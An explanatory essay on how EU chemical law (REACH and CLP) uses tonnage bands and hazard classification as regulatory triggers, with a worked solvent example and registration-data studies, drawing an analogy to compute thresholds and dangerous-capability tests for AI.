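# Tonnage bands and hazard classification in EU chemical law, and what they suggest for compute thresholds and dangerous-capability tests in AI

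## Why regulators use quantity and hazard as triggers

The European Union regulates chemicals mainly through two regulations. REACH (Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006, on the registration, evaluation, authorisation and restriction of chemicals) requires companies to supply safety data on the substances they make or import, with more data required at higher annual tonnages. CLP (Regulation (EC) No 1272/2008, on classification, labelling and packaging) requires companies to classify substances by the kind of harm they can do. Some further duties depend on that classification, often regardless of quantity. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) runs REACH and checks what companies submit.

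A trigger is a condition that places a legal duty on a company once the company meets it. EU chemical law has two main triggers, the quantity of a substance and its harmful properties. AI regulators face a similar choice between measuring the computation used to train a model, which is fairly easy, and testing whether the model can do dangerous things, which is more direct but much harder.

### Hazard, exposure and risk

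Ranking substances by quantity can give the opposite order to ranking them by hazard. In a hypothetical case, a laboratory makes 50 grams a year of a toxicant that kills an adult at one milligram, and a factory makes 5,000 tonnes a year of a mild irritant that only reddens the skin. The factory's output weighs 100 million times as much, but the toxicant is far more harmful per dose, and the laboratory makes 50,000 lethal doses of it a year.

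Neither the quantity ranking nor the hazard ranking shows which substance will hurt more people. If the laboratory keeps its toxicant in a sealed glovebox while the irritant goes into washing-up liquid, the irritant will cause nearly all the injuries, and they will be minor. If the toxicant gets into a ventilation duct, it could hurt more people than the irritant does, and more seriously.

Toxicologists have separate words for the things at play here. *Hazard* is the capacity of a substance to cause harm, whatever the amount of contact with it. *Exposure* is how much people or the environment come into contact with it. *Risk* is the likelihood and severity of harm, and it depends on both. An explainer from Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, BfR's *Why a tiger is a hazard, but not necessarily a risk*, gives the standard illustration: a tiger in a zoo enclosure could still maul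 someone, but visitors run little risk from it. The same page has a chemical example. Bitter apricot kernels release hydrogen cyanide when people chew them, and people who keep to the consumption advice should expect no ill effects. (The words vary between disciplines, as BfR admits. These are the meanings that risk assessors use.)

Sweden's chemicals agency compresses all this into a formula. In KEMI's *Hazard and risk assessment of chemicals* it reads:

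Hazard × Exposure = Risk

The multiplication sign in "risk = hazard × exposure" is shorthand for a comparison. An assessor works out how the harm varies with the dose, estimates the dose that people receive, and compares the two. The formula does correctly imply that the risk is zero if either factor is zero.

Risk is expensive to establish because it depends on exposure as well as hazard. A substance has the same hazardous properties everywhere, so one good set of tests can serve the whole world. But exposure, as KEMI notes, varies with working conditions, waste handling and even climate, so someone has to study it for each place and use.

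### Choosing what to assess

No regulator can examine every chemical on the market. ICCA's *Knowledge Information Sharing Study* (2020), a joint project of the chemical industry's international association and the UN Environment Programme, estimated that 40,000 to 60,000 industrial chemicals are in commerce worldwide. About 6,000 of them make up more than 99% of the volume. Quantity is an attractive trigger because a regulator who examines those 6,000 covers nearly all the tonnage, though at least 34,000 chemicals then go unexamined.

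Testing is also expensive. The European Commission's *Strategy for a future Chemicals Policy* (2001), the White Paper that proposed REACH, put the basic package of tests at about EUR 85,000 per substance, the next level of testing at roughly EUR 250,000 and the highest at EUR 325,000. About 30,000 older substances were then on sale in volumes above one tonne, so the basic package for all of them would have cost about EUR 2.55 billion. The Commission's estimate for its whole programme was lower, at EUR 2.1 billion over 11 years, presumably because it planned to require much less testing for the roughly 20,000 substances sold at 1 to 10 tonnes.

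A regulator needs a way to decide where to focus its effort, based on something officials can check before anyone has assessed the risk. The EU's earlier rules failed on this point. Authorities could demand further tests on an older substance only after they had proven that it might present a serious risk. The European Commission observed that this was "almost impossible" to prove without test results. By 2001 the authorities had picked out about 140 of these substances for full risk assessment and had finished only a small number.

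Regulators can avoid that circle by using quantity, because a company knows its yearly tonnage from its own records. Tonnage serves as a *proxy*, an easily measured stand-in for something hard to measure, in this case mostly exposure. KEMI advises authorities that lack detailed exposure data to start with cruder information, such as the volume that companies produce, import or sell. The member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, made the same substitution in 1991 when they chose high-volume chemicals for a joint assessment programme.

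Tonnage is a rough proxy for exposure. A thousand tonnes of an intermediate that stays inside closed pipework until the plant uses it up will reach almost nobody, while two tonnes of a perfume ingredient may reach many people. The European Commission accepted the point about intermediates in 2001, when it proposed lighter testing for those kept under rigorous containment.

Hazard is closer than quantity to what regulators care about, since it is one of the two components of risk. But a hazard trigger works only for known hazards, and it applies whether or not anyone comes into contact with the substance.

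### Two ways for a trigger to go wrong

A trigger can miss a dangerous case, in which a substance will hurt people, or impose the duty on a company in a harmless case, in which it won't. "Dangerous" and "harmless" refer here to risk, so a deadly substance that never leaves its glovebox counts as a harmless case.

If the toxicant in the invented example does leak, a trigger set at one tonne a year covers the irritant but not the toxicant. A trigger set at "lethal below ten milligrams" does the reverse, which is much better, provided that somebody has tested the toxicant. If nobody has, the hazard trigger misses it too. If the toxicant stays in its glovebox, the hazard trigger applies to a case that causes no harm.

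Companies that handle less than one tonne of a substance a year do not have to register it under REACH, even if it is highly toxic. Rudén and Hansson (2009), in *Registration, Evaluation, and Authorization of Chemicals (REACH) Is but the First Step*, called it obvious that a highly toxic substance below that line may cause more problems than a less toxic one in much larger volumes. They attributed the exclusion to a political compromise made to get the law working at all.

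Lowering a tonnage threshold means the law misses fewer dangerous substances but covers more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. The two errors also affect different groups. When a trigger misses a dangerous substance, the harm falls on workers, consumers or wildlife. When it covers a harmless one, a company pays for needless tests, laboratory animals are used in them, and officials have less time for other files. How much this second error matters depends a good deal on the duty, because an unnecessary data file is a nuisance but an unnecessary ban can take a useful product off the market.

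People who weigh these drawbacks differently want different triggers. ChemSec, a campaign group, argues for hazard in *Hazard and risk in EU chemicals legislation* (2026). It wants lawmakers to control the most harmful chemicals based on their intrinsic properties and a general concern about exposure, which EU lawyers call the generic risk approach. This is quicker than a specific risk assessment, which requires detailed calculations for each use, and it should miss fewer harmful uses. It will also sometimes restrict uses that a detailed calculation would have cleared. BfR describes a related mistake among the public, who often treat the presence of a substance in food as a problem even where scientists expect no harm.

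### Chemical data before REACH

Tonnage steps are older than REACH. The EU began to require notification of "new" substances in 1981, and Rogers (2003), in *The European Commission's White Paper "Strategy for a Future Chemicals Policy"*, gives the cut-off as 18 September of that year. Substances that came onto the market after that date had to be tested, but "existing" substances, those already on the market, did not.

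For new substances, the duties started at 10 kilograms and grew at 100 kilograms, 1 tonne, 10 tonnes, 100 tonnes and 1,000 tonnes. Below one tonne, the tests dealt mainly with acute effects, which appear soon after a short exposure. At one tonne, the company had to provide a standard package called the "base set". The higher steps added expensive studies on long-term exposure, reproduction and cancer. Part of the reasoning was commercial. Sales of a few hundred kilograms will not pay for a cancer study, so tonnage was a proxy for what a company could afford as well as for exposure.

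The scheme worked on its own terms. The European Commission credited it with "substantial and reliable knowledge" about the roughly 2,700 new substances that had come through it by 2001. About 70% of them had turned out to be dangerous in some respect. The legal category of dangerous substances included skin irritants as well as carcinogens, and new substances are not a random sample of all chemicals. Still, the figure gives little reason to assume that an untested substance is probably safe.

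Companies had declared 100,106 existing substances in 1981, and these made up more than 99% of the volume on the market. A firm with 20 kilograms of a new dye had to test it, but one with 20,000 tonnes of an old solvent had no comparable duty. In effect, the strongest trigger was the date a substance reached the market, which has nothing to do with either hazard or exposure. The European Commission also thought the arrangement had held back innovation, including the development of safer chemicals, because the burden fell on new substances.

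How little did anyone know about the old substances? The best count came from the European Chemicals Bureau, the Commission's technical office for chemicals at the time. Allanou, Hansen and van der Bilt (1999), in *Public Availability of Data on EU High Production Volume Chemicals*, went through IUCLID, the Bureau's database, and compared its contents with the base set that a new substance needed at one tonne. They looked only at high production volume chemicals, which CORDIS's *EU chemical database sets the standard* defines as those that a single producer makes in quantities above 1,000 tonnes a year. The results were as follows:

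| Public data on the chemical | Share of high-volume chemicals |
|---|---|
| Equal to the base set | 14% |
| Some, but less than the base set | 65% |
| None | 21% |

The count covered only public data, though it found more than most earlier studies had, and companies may have held more in their own files. But regulators and factories that buy a substance cannot act on studies they have not seen. The US Environmental Protection Agency had found similar gaps in 1998. Of about 2,800 high-volume chemicals on the American market, 7% had a complete set of basic toxicity data and 43% had none.

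These substances had the *largest* volumes, so a regulator concerned with exposure would have examined them first. The European Commission wrote that controls on asbestos, benzene and the insecticide DDT came only after the damage, because nobody had known enough about their effects before industry used them in large quantities. Rudén and Hansson name the missing hazard data as a major justification for the reform that became REACH.

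The 2001 proposal dropped the date trigger and kept quantity and hazard. The Commission expected companies to register about 30,000 substances above one tonne. Authorities would evaluate around 5,000 of them, mostly because they exceeded 100 tonnes. Around 1,400 would need special permission for each use because of their hazards, whatever the tonnage. Most of these would be carcinogenic, mutagenic or toxic to reproduction (CMR). Authorities had already classified 850 substances in the two more serious CMR categories, and the Commission allowed for another 500 that future testing might reveal. If that guess was right, more than a third of the serious CMR substances in use were still unidentified, and a hazard trigger would have missed them until someone tested them.

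REACH entered into force on 1 June 2007. It sorts registrations into four bands by tonnes per year for each manufacturer or importer: 1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000, and 1,000 or more. Companies had to register the largest volumes first, by 2010, and the smallest by 31 May 2018. Since then, according to the European Parliament's summary, companies may not make or import more than one tonne of a substance a year without registering it.

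### Training compute and dangerous-capability tests

The quantity that AI rules count is *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. During training, a language model predicts the next piece of a text, the software compares the prediction with the real text, and then it slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Each parameter costs about two operations per piece of text for the prediction and about four more for the correction, which gives a common rule of thumb:

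training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (pieces of text in training)

A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion pieces of text would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer can also calculate this figure from the hardware, since 5,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would perform about that many operations in 35 days. Both calculations can be done before training starts. A *compute threshold* is the number of operations above which a legal duty applies or is presumed to apply.

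A *dangerous-capability test* is meant to show directly whether a model can do, or help people do, specific harmful things. Testers might give the model a simulated computer network and see whether it can break in. They might ask it about the steps in making a biological weapon at which amateurs usually fail. Or they might give one group of volunteers the model and another group only a search engine, and compare how far each gets with a harmless stand-in task. If the results reach a *capability threshold*, a level of dangerous capability set beforehand, the developer has to put specified safeguards in place. Testing takes specialists and time, and it requires a model to test, so the results come later than the FLOP count. A low score may also only mean that the testers failed to bring out the model's full abilities.

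Compute, like tonnage, is a number that the company already has, and a capability test, like a toxicity test, checks for the capacity to do harm. But tonnage is mainly a proxy for exposure, whereas regulators use compute to guess at what a model can do. AI regulators still need a trigger for the same reason that chemical regulators did, because developers keep releasing models and no authority can examine each one in depth. The comparison therefore concerns which dangerous cases each kind of trigger misses, which harmless ones it catches, and whether regulators who can use both should let the easily obtained number decide who has to take the more demanding test.

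## How REACH combines tonnage and hazard in its legal text

REACH mainly uses tonnage to decide what a company must find out about a substance and hazard to decide what the company must then do about it, though several provisions use both. The law, the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006), has about 140 articles and 17 annexes, and 62 acts had amended it by the end of 2020. The latest consolidated version, which merges the original text with its amendments, dates from 23 October 2025. According to KEMI's *The REACH Regulation*, no further amendments were outstanding in March 2026.

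### The one-tonne floor and the tonnage bands

Article 6 requires registration from one tonne a year, and Article 5, headed "No data, no market", bans manufacture and sale without it.

The one-tonne registration threshold applies to each company separately. An importer bringing in 1.1 tonnes of a substance has to register, but three importers bringing in 0.9 tonnes each do not, even though 2.7 tonnes enter the EU in total.

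In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, the European Union gave two reasons for using quantity. Under Recital 25, the duty to assess a substance should apply only above a certain volume, so that companies can bear the cost. Under Recital 34, data requirements should rise with volume because volume gives "an indication of the potential for exposure". The pre-2007 rules for new substances were based on the same two reasons.

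Annexes VII to X list the required data, with one annex for each band. They are cumulative, as reachonline.eu's *Guidance Note on Fulfilling the Requirements of Annexes VI to XI* explains, so a company that reaches a new band adds that annex to the earlier ones. The main additions are these:

| Tonnes a year per company | Annex added | Main health tests | Main environmental tests |
|---|---|---|---|
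| 1 to 10 | VII | Skin and eye irritation, skin allergy, mutations in bacteria, harm from a single swallowed dose | Short-term harm to water fleas, growth of algae, biodegradation |
| 10 to 100 | VIII | Genetic damage in mammalian cells, 28-day repeated dosing, screening for reproductive harm | Short-term harm to fish, breakdown in water |
| 100 to 1,000 | IX | 90-day repeated dosing, harm to the unborn in one species | Long-term harm to fish and water fleas, build-up in aquatic animals |
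| 1,000 or more | X | Harm to the unborn in a second species, extended one-generation reproductive study, in some cases a cancer study | Long-term harm to soil and sediment organisms |

Annex VII also asks for physical and chemical properties such as boiling point, flammability and solubility in water.

The table simplifies the annexes, which contain many conditions. For example, tonnage, hazard and exposure all affect the requirements for the extended one-generation study, in which a laboratory doses adult animals and follows their offspring into adulthood. The study is a standard requirement at 1,000 tonnes. At 100 tonnes, a company needs it only if earlier studies have shown harm to reproductive organs or given some other reason for concern. The laboratory has to breed a further generation only if consumers or professional users have significant exposure *and* there is a specific warning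 sign, such as genetic damage in living animals.

Tonnage determines which tests REACH requires by default, but a company can sometimes avoid them. Article 13 lets it use computer models or data on a chemically similar substance instead, subject to conditions in Annex XI. It can also omit the repeated-dose and reproductive tests in Annex VIII, and any test in Annexes IX and X, if it can justify this with information on exposure and the safety measures in place.

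The more expensive tests also come later than the table suggests. A company submits the information required by Annexes VII and VIII when it registers, but for Annexes IX and X it submits proposals for any tests it still needs to run, and ECHA decides whether they should go ahead. If a proposal involves vertebrate animals, ECHA first publishes it and gives others 45 days to send in existing data, because REACH allows such tests only as a last resort.

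A company can sell more than 1,000 tonnes a year of a substance before anyone has run the tests required at that tonnage. Sales can start three weeks after the company submits its registration, unless ECHA objects. In that time ECHA checks only that the dossier is complete. Article 20 expressly excludes any assessment of the quality of the data, which ECHA can examine later in a separate compliance check.

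Companies that register the same substance normally submit their hazard data jointly, and each pays only for the data that its own band requires. A company with 6 tonnes can benefit from studies that a competitor with 2,000 tonnes had to commission. But if all the suppliers are small, nobody has to commission those studies.

### Duties that follow from hazard at any quantity

Hazard-based duties begin with CLP. Before a company sells a substance, it must compare the available information with the criteria for each hazard class, such as flammability, skin irritation or carcinogenicity, and classify the substance. If the substance is hazardous, the company must label it with the right warnings and package it safely. These duties apply at any quantity, even to a 10-gram bottle.

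For reproductive toxicity, category 1A covers known human toxicants, based largely on human evidence. Category 1B covers presumed ones, based largely on animal evidence. Category 2 covers suspected ones, where the evidence is weaker. Carcinogenicity and mutagenicity have similar categories.

A company must also notify ECHA of the classification within a month of putting the substance on the market, unless it has already supplied it in a registration. ECHA publishes the classifications in an inventory. This duty to notify covers every substance that needs registration, and hazardous substances at any tonnage. A company with less than a tonne of a substance that it believes to be harmless does not have to notify ECHA, which may therefore never learn that the substance is on sale.

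CLP requires new tests only for physical hazards such as explosiveness, and only if adequate data are missing. For health and environmental hazards, the company has to find and evaluate existing information, so if there is no study of reproductive effects, it will not classify the substance for them. A missing classification can therefore mean either that a test found no hazard or that nobody has run one.

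Companies do most of this classification themselves. For the most serious hazards, including CMR properties, the EU can also adopt a *harmonised* classification, which binds every supplier. A national authority or a company makes a proposal, ECHA's Committee for Risk Assessment gives an opinion, and the Commission adds the substance to a list in CLP.

Several REACH duties depend on these hazards. The simplest is the duty to provide a safety data sheet, a document with 16 standard headings that covers topics such as first aid, storage and protective equipment. Article 31 requires suppliers to give business customers a sheet for any substance that meets the CLP criteria for a hazard, regardless of the quantity sold.

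The most hazardous substances can become substances of very high concern (SVHCs). Article 57 covers:

- substances that meet the criteria for CMR categories 1A and 1B;
- substances that are persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic (PBT), meaning that they break down slowly, build up in living things and cause harm;
- substances that are very persistent and very bioaccumulative (vPvB), even without proof of toxicity;
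- other substances of equivalent concern, such as hormone disruptors, which authorities identify case by case.

A member state, or ECHA at the Commission's request, prepares a dossier to show that a substance meets one of the criteria in Article 57, none of which depends on quantity. If no one comments, ECHA puts the substance on the "candidate list". If there are comments, a committee of member states has to agree unanimously, and if it doesn't, the Commission prepares a decision.

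Some duties apply as soon as a substance is added to the candidate list. Anyone who supplies an article, meaning a manufactured object such as a chair or a cable, must tell business customers if it contains more than 0.1% of an SVHC by weight. If consumers ask, the supplier must give them the same information within 45 days.

The EU can then move the substance from the candidate list to Annex XIV, the authorisation list. After a "sunset date", nobody may use the substance, or sell it for use, without permission from the Commission, again at any tonnage. Some uses are exempt, as are mixtures that contain very little of the substance.

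Hazard triggers the authorisation duty, but risk plays a large part in the Commission's decision. The Commission must grant authorisation if the applicant shows that the risk is adequately controlled. Applicants cannot use this route for substances with no identifiable safe level, or for PBT and vPvB substances. They must instead show that the social and economic benefits outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists.

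Restriction, the other main control, is usually based on risk. Under Article 68(1), the EU can limit or ban a substance when it finds an unacceptable risk that needs EU-wide action. ECHA's committees give opinions on the risk and the economic effects, and lawmakers must consider the availability of alternatives.

Article 68(2) lets the Commission propose restrictions on consumer use of CMR substances in categories 1A and 1B without the usual dossier and committee opinions. This is an example of the generic risk approach that ChemSec defends. The European Union lists many of these substances in appendices to Annex XVII, with separate lists for carcinogens, mutagens and reproductive toxicants. Suppliers may not sell the listed substances to the general public, either pure or in mixtures above a set concentration.

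### Provisions that use tonnage and hazard together

The chemical safety report is the clearest example of how a tonnage trigger can lead to a hazard trigger. A company that registers 10 tonnes or more of a substance a year must assess the substance's hazards and document the results in the report (Article 14). If the substance turns out to be PBT or vPvB, or falls into any of the hazard classes listed in Article 14(4), the company must also estimate exposure for each use that its registration covers and characterise the risk by comparing exposure with hazard. It must apply measures that adequately control the risk, and pass on the relevant conditions of use with the safety data sheet.

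REACH requires a full risk assessment only when a substance meets both the tonnage and hazard criteria. Nine tonnes of a known carcinogen do not require a chemical safety report, although other hazard duties still apply. The report for 5,000 tonnes of a substance with no identified hazard can stop after the hazard assessment. This spares companies from modelling exposure to harmless substances, but it also leaves exposure unexamined when a hazard goes undetected.

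**Annex III** uses predicted hazard to vary the data requirements in the lowest band. It applies only to "phase-in" substances, mostly those on the EU's 1981 inventory of existing chemicals. A company that registers 1 to 10 tonnes of such a substance must supply the full Annex VII data if either of these conditions holds:

1. Models or other evidence predict that the substance is likely to be CMR category 1A or 1B, PBT or vPvB.
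2. The substance has dispersed or diffuse uses, particularly in consumer products, and the evidence predicts that it is likely to meet the criteria for any health or environmental hazard class.

If neither condition holds, the company must supply only the physical and chemical properties, plus any other relevant information it already has. Recital 34 explains this concession as a way to limit the effect on low-volume substances. Companies also have a small incentive to submit more, because ECHA charges no registration fee in this band for a dossier with the full Annex VII data.

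The last registration deadline for phase-in substances passed in 2018, but Annex III still seems to have an effect. Article 12 keeps the distinction between phase-in and other substances, and the definition of a phase-in substance depends on its history, such as its place on the 1981 inventory, not on the deadline. On that wording, a company that starts importing 5 tonnes of an old substance today can still use lighter requirements that are unavailable for the same amount of a new one.

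A more serious limitation of Annex III is that it can leave a predicted hazard untested. If a model predicts that a substance harms reproduction, the company must supply the Annex VII data, which include tests for skin allergy and bacterial mutations but no reproductive study.

Under **Article 7(2)**, a producer or importer must notify ECHA if its articles contain an SVHC on the candidate list at a concentration above 0.1% by weight and in a total amount above one tonne a year. The duty does not apply if the company can rule out exposure during normal use and disposal, or if someone has already registered the substance for that use.

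Suppose vinyl flooring contains 0.5% of an SVHC. An importer of 300 tonnes of flooring brings in 1.5 tonnes of the substance and may have to notify ECHA, while an importer of 150 tonnes brings in 0.75 tonnes and does not. Both still have to tell their business customers about the substance, because that duty depends on concentration alone.

**Article 58(3)** helps ECHA decide which SVHCs to recommend first for the authorisation list. Priority normally goes to substances with PBT or vPvB properties, wide dispersive use, or high volumes. The number of additions also depends on how many applications ECHA can handle. Because every candidate is already highly hazardous, a reproductive toxicant gets no priority for its hazard, and its ranking depends on its volume and how widely people use it.

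**Article 23** set the deadlines for registering phase-in substances when REACH began. Companies had to register in three waves:

| Deadline | Phase-in substances due |
|---|---|
| 1 December 2010 | All from 1,000 tonnes; those classified as very toxic to aquatic life, with possible long-term effects, from 100 tonnes; those classified as CMR 1 or 2 (now 1A and 1B) from 1 tonne |
| 1 June 2013 | All others from 100 tonnes |
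| 1 June 2018 | All others from 1 tonne |

The first row sets lower tonnage thresholds for more hazardous substances. A serious CMR substance at 1 tonne a year had the same deadline as an ordinary substance at 1,000 tonnes, and for severe aquatic toxicity the threshold was 100 tonnes. But the lower thresholds applied only to substances that already had the classification. A carcinogen at 6 tonnes a year that nobody had identified was due seven and a half years later, at the same time as harmless substances in that quantity.

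### Exemptions

Some substances need little or no registration data at any tonnage. REACH does not apply to waste or to radioactive substances covered by EU radiation law. Substances are exempt from registration and authorisation when used in medicines or as food additives, and REACH treats approved pesticide ingredients as already registered. Annex IV exempts substances such as glucose because enough is known about them to expect minimal risk, so hazard data can remove a duty as well as impose one.

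**Polymers**, the long-chain molecules that make up plastics, are exempt from registration and evaluation whatever their tonnage, but can still be subject to authorisation and restriction. A polymer manufacturer must register the monomers, the small molecules that link up to form the chain, if no supplier has already done so. This duty applies only if the monomer makes up at least 2% of the polymer by weight and totals at least one tonne a year.

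**Intermediates** are substances made to be turned into other substances. REACH does not apply to an intermediate that never leaves the reaction equipment. If a company isolates an intermediate and then stores or transports it, the company must register it from one tonne, but has to submit only the data it already has, provided that it keeps the substance under strictly controlled conditions. For transported intermediates above 1,000 tonnes, it must add the Annex VII data, which an ordinary new substance needs at one tonne. Strict containment therefore raises the tonnage threshold for that data by a factor of about a thousand. Isolated intermediates are also exempt from authorisation.

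REACH has two exemptions for research. It defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, which is already below the registration threshold. Development work on products and processes can involve larger amounts, and a company can postpone registration for five years if it notifies ECHA and works alone or with named customers. ECHA can extend this period and can require the company to keep the substance away from the public.

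REACH's rules for intermediates and research correct for cases where tonnage is a poor proxy for exposure, but they rely on the company's own account of its containment, at least until an inspector visits.

### A worked example: one solvent at four tonnages

Suppose a solvent harms unborn children, but nobody knows it. The solvent is on the 1981 inventory, and one company makes it for use in paint stripper. Nobody has studied it, and for simplicity it has no other hazards, which would be unusual for a solvent. Whether the company has to look for this harm depends on how much of the solvent it sells.

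At 0.8 tonnes a year, the company does not have to register the solvent. CLP requires it to check the existing information, but there is none, so it sells the solvent without a health warning and has no classification to notify.

At **6 tonnes**, the company must register the solvent. If models predict nothing worrying, Annex III lets the company supply only the physical and chemical properties. If a model does flag the solvent, the company must also supply the rest of the Annex VII information. The solvent passes every one of these tests. It does not irritate skin or eyes, cause allergies, cause mutations in bacteria or poison an animal in a single dose. The dossier is then complete, although it contains no information on effects on pregnancy.

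At **10 tonnes**, Annex VIII applies, which includes the first standard test for the effect. In this screening study, a laboratory doses male and female rats before mating and keeps dosing the females through pregnancy and the first days of nursing. It then counts the pregnancies and checks the pups. The test is fairly small, with a target of at least eight pregnant females at each dose, compared with about 20 in the full studies.

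That difference in size matters for weak effects. If a dose harms one litter in ten, the chance of seeing at least one affected litter among eight is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. Among 20 litters it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Even then, one affected litter would prove little, because some litters have problems without any chemical exposure. The eight-litter study done at 60 tonnes would probably detect a strong effect, but it could easily miss a weak one.

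At **1,200 tonnes**, the company must also propose studies of harm to unborn animals in two species and the extended one-generation study. These studies are far more likely to settle the question. The company can sell the solvent while ECHA considers the proposals and the laboratories run the studies.

Now suppose that the evidence comes in, and the EU gives the solvent a harmonised classification as toxic to reproduction, category 1B. The two situations compare as follows:

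| Tonnes a year | Hazard unknown: standard test for reproductive harm | Classified 1B: main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | None | Warning label, notification to ECHA, safety data sheet; consumer ban once the solvent is in Annex XVII; possible SVHC listing and authorisation |
| 6 | None | The same, plus registration with the full Annex VII data |
| 60 | Screening study | The same, plus Annex VIII data and a chemical safety report with an exposure assessment |
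| 1,200 | Screening study, then full studies after ECHA's approval | The same, plus Annex IX and X requirements and a higher priority for the authorisation list |

The heaviest duties, listed in the right-hand column, apply in all four rows. Workers who handle 0.8 tonnes get the same warning as those who handle 1,200 tonnes, and the ban on consumer sales applies at any tonnage. The middle column lists the sources of knowledge about the hazard, and the standard tests provide none for the two smaller tonnages. In law, the hazard trigger is independent of tonnage, but in practice it depends on data that companies must produce only from 10 tonnes upwards.

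There are other ways to discover the hazard. A university might study the solvent, a foreign regulator might ask for tests, or doctors might notice a pattern among painters. A second company might sell 60 tonnes and run the screening study. Anyone in the supply chain who learns of a new hazard has to tell the supplier (Article 34). A national authority that evaluates a substance can demand data beyond the standard annexes (Article 46).

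The last of these has a gap at low tonnages. The authority addresses its demand to the registrants, and at 0.8 tonnes there are none. At 6 tonnes there is one, but Article 50 lets that registrant stop production when it receives the draft decision, and in most cases the authority then cannot ask for anything further.

Companies in the lower bands also have little reason to test voluntarily. A study costs money even if it finds no harm and leaves the company's duties unchanged. If it does find harm, the company must add a warning label and supply a safety data sheet, and may face a ban on consumer sales. Some companies will test anyway, out of conscience or fear of liability, but they gain little under REACH and CLP by doing so.

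If sales of the solvent rise from 6 to 12 tonnes, the company has to provide the screening study. If the study clearly shows a hazard, the company must classify and relabel a product it may have been selling for years. Once the result is public, a competitor selling 0.8 tonnes must take it into account and relabel too.

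## What studies of registration data show about the tonnage trigger

Companies sell thousands of real substances, like the invented solvent in that example, at tonnages where REACH requires no test for reproductive harm. At higher tonnages, many companies have not supplied data that the law requires. Lower thresholds would produce more data on low-volume substances, but filling the gaps in non-compliant dossiers requires enforcement.

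### Data that REACH does not require

*Analysis of health concerns not addressed by REACH for low tonnage chemicals*, by Botham, Cronin and colleagues (2023), compares the standard tests in each tonnage band with eight questions about health. For each question, they judged whether the tests would give full information, some or none. "Full" means enough to classify the substance or set a safe dose, and "some" means enough to identify only the clear cases.

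| Health concern | 1 to 10 tonnes | 10 to 100 | 100 to 1,000 | 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin and eye damage | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Allergy | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| Short-term exposure | Some | Full | Full | Full |
| Damage to genes | Some | Full | Full | Full |
| Exposure over months | None | Some | Full | Full |
| Exposure over years | None | None | Some | Full |
| Cancer | Some | Some | Some | Full, if the company has to run a long-term study |
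| Fertility and the unborn or developing child | None | Some | Some | Full |
| **Registered substances** | **4,901 (39%)** | **2,857 (23%)** | **2,346 (19%)** | **2,335 (19%)** |

Their headline figure is that 62% of substances have information "limited to acute exposure, sensitisation and genotoxicity". This is the sum of the two lowest bands, or 7,758 substances out of 12,439. (The abstract also mentions a database of more than 20,000 registered substances, but the percentages do not refer to that total.)

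The description fits the lowest band better than the one above it, where the 28-day and screening studies give some information on repeated exposure and reproduction. By a stricter count, REACH requires no information at all on repeated exposure or reproduction for 39% of substances. Even the test for short-term harm in the lowest band is crude, since it mainly records whether a single swallowed dose kills the animal.

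These figures describe what the law requires, and a dossier can contain more or less than that. Botham and colleagues warn against concluding that companies have failed to evaluate the other 81% of substances properly. Five of the ten authors work for Syngenta, BASF, Dow or Unilever. A substance that people touch briefly and rarely may not need a two-year study. But tonnage doesn't indicate which substances those are, and the paper considers it inevitable that the data on many substances don't match people's exposure to them.

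The Annex III concession explains very little of the gap. The European Commission's *Review of certain provisions of Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2020) used ECHA's records from the end of 2019, when companies had registered 9,520 substances at 1 to 10 tonnes. Only 256 of these, or 2.7%, had the reduced data set, and the rest had the full Annex VII data.

The same records hint at how many hazards this leaves undiscovered. Companies had registered 5,744 substances with full Annex VII data at 1 to 10 tonnes and no higher. Of these, 85 (1.5%) were CMR substances in categories 1A or 1B. Another 3,520 substances had registrations both in this band and above it, and 209 of those (5.9%) were CMR substances.

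If the low-tonnage substances had the same rate as the others, about 340 of them would be CMR substances instead of 85. Missing tests could account for some of that difference. But the two groups also differ in other ways, and scientists have had more reason to study high-volume substances regardless of what the law required, so 340 is not an estimate of the true number. An earlier study for the Commission used simulated data to estimate that the lowest band contained more than 100 unidentified CMR substances.

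### Small registrations that add up

REACH counts each company's tonnage separately, so twenty companies could sell 9 tonnes each, 180 tonnes in total, and none would have to supply the screening study for reproductive harm.

The best available figures on how often this happens cover only the 294 CMR substances that companies had registered at 1 to 10 tonnes. According to the European Commission, 244 of them had between one and five registrants in that band, and three had more than 99. Ethylene oxide, one of those three, had 188. At 1 to 10 tonnes each, those companies would together account for between 188 and 1,880 tonnes a year.

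Ethylene oxide is a carcinogenic gas that other companies make in far larger quantities, so its hazards are well known. Some of the 188 registrants may also import polymers and register ethylene oxide as a monomer, although it is already bound into the polymer's chain. Adding up tonnages would better measure the amount on the market, but the total would still be a rough proxy for exposure.

Substances that have only small registrants are more worrying. The Commission's figures imply that few known CMR substances of this kind are registered in large total amounts. It assumed six customers per registration, so its total of 1,278 customers for the 85 substances with no registration above 10 tonnes means 213 registrations. That is an average of 2.5 registrations, and so at most 25 tonnes, per substance. A few substances could still have much larger totals, and the calculation does not cover the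 other 5,659 substances with no registration above 10 tonnes, whose hazards are less well known. It also leaves out companies below one tonne, which do not have to register.

Some companies may also choose to stay below a tonnage threshold. Before the 2018 deadline, ECHA commissioned a study of small and medium-sized firms' registration plans. According to HBW Insight's *ECHA’s 2013 Report Targets Advice To Low-Tonnage REACH Registrants* (2014), firms were considering offering fewer products and producing less to avoid the cost. Lower production reduces exposure if no other supplier makes up the difference. If a second small supplier does, the total stays the same but the duty no longer applies.

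### The review of the lowest band

Article 138 of REACH requires the Commission to review whether the duties at 1 to 10 tonnes are too light. The Commission has to decide whether companies should supply more hazard data, and whether they should write a chemical safety report below 10 tonnes when they already know that a substance is a serious CMR.

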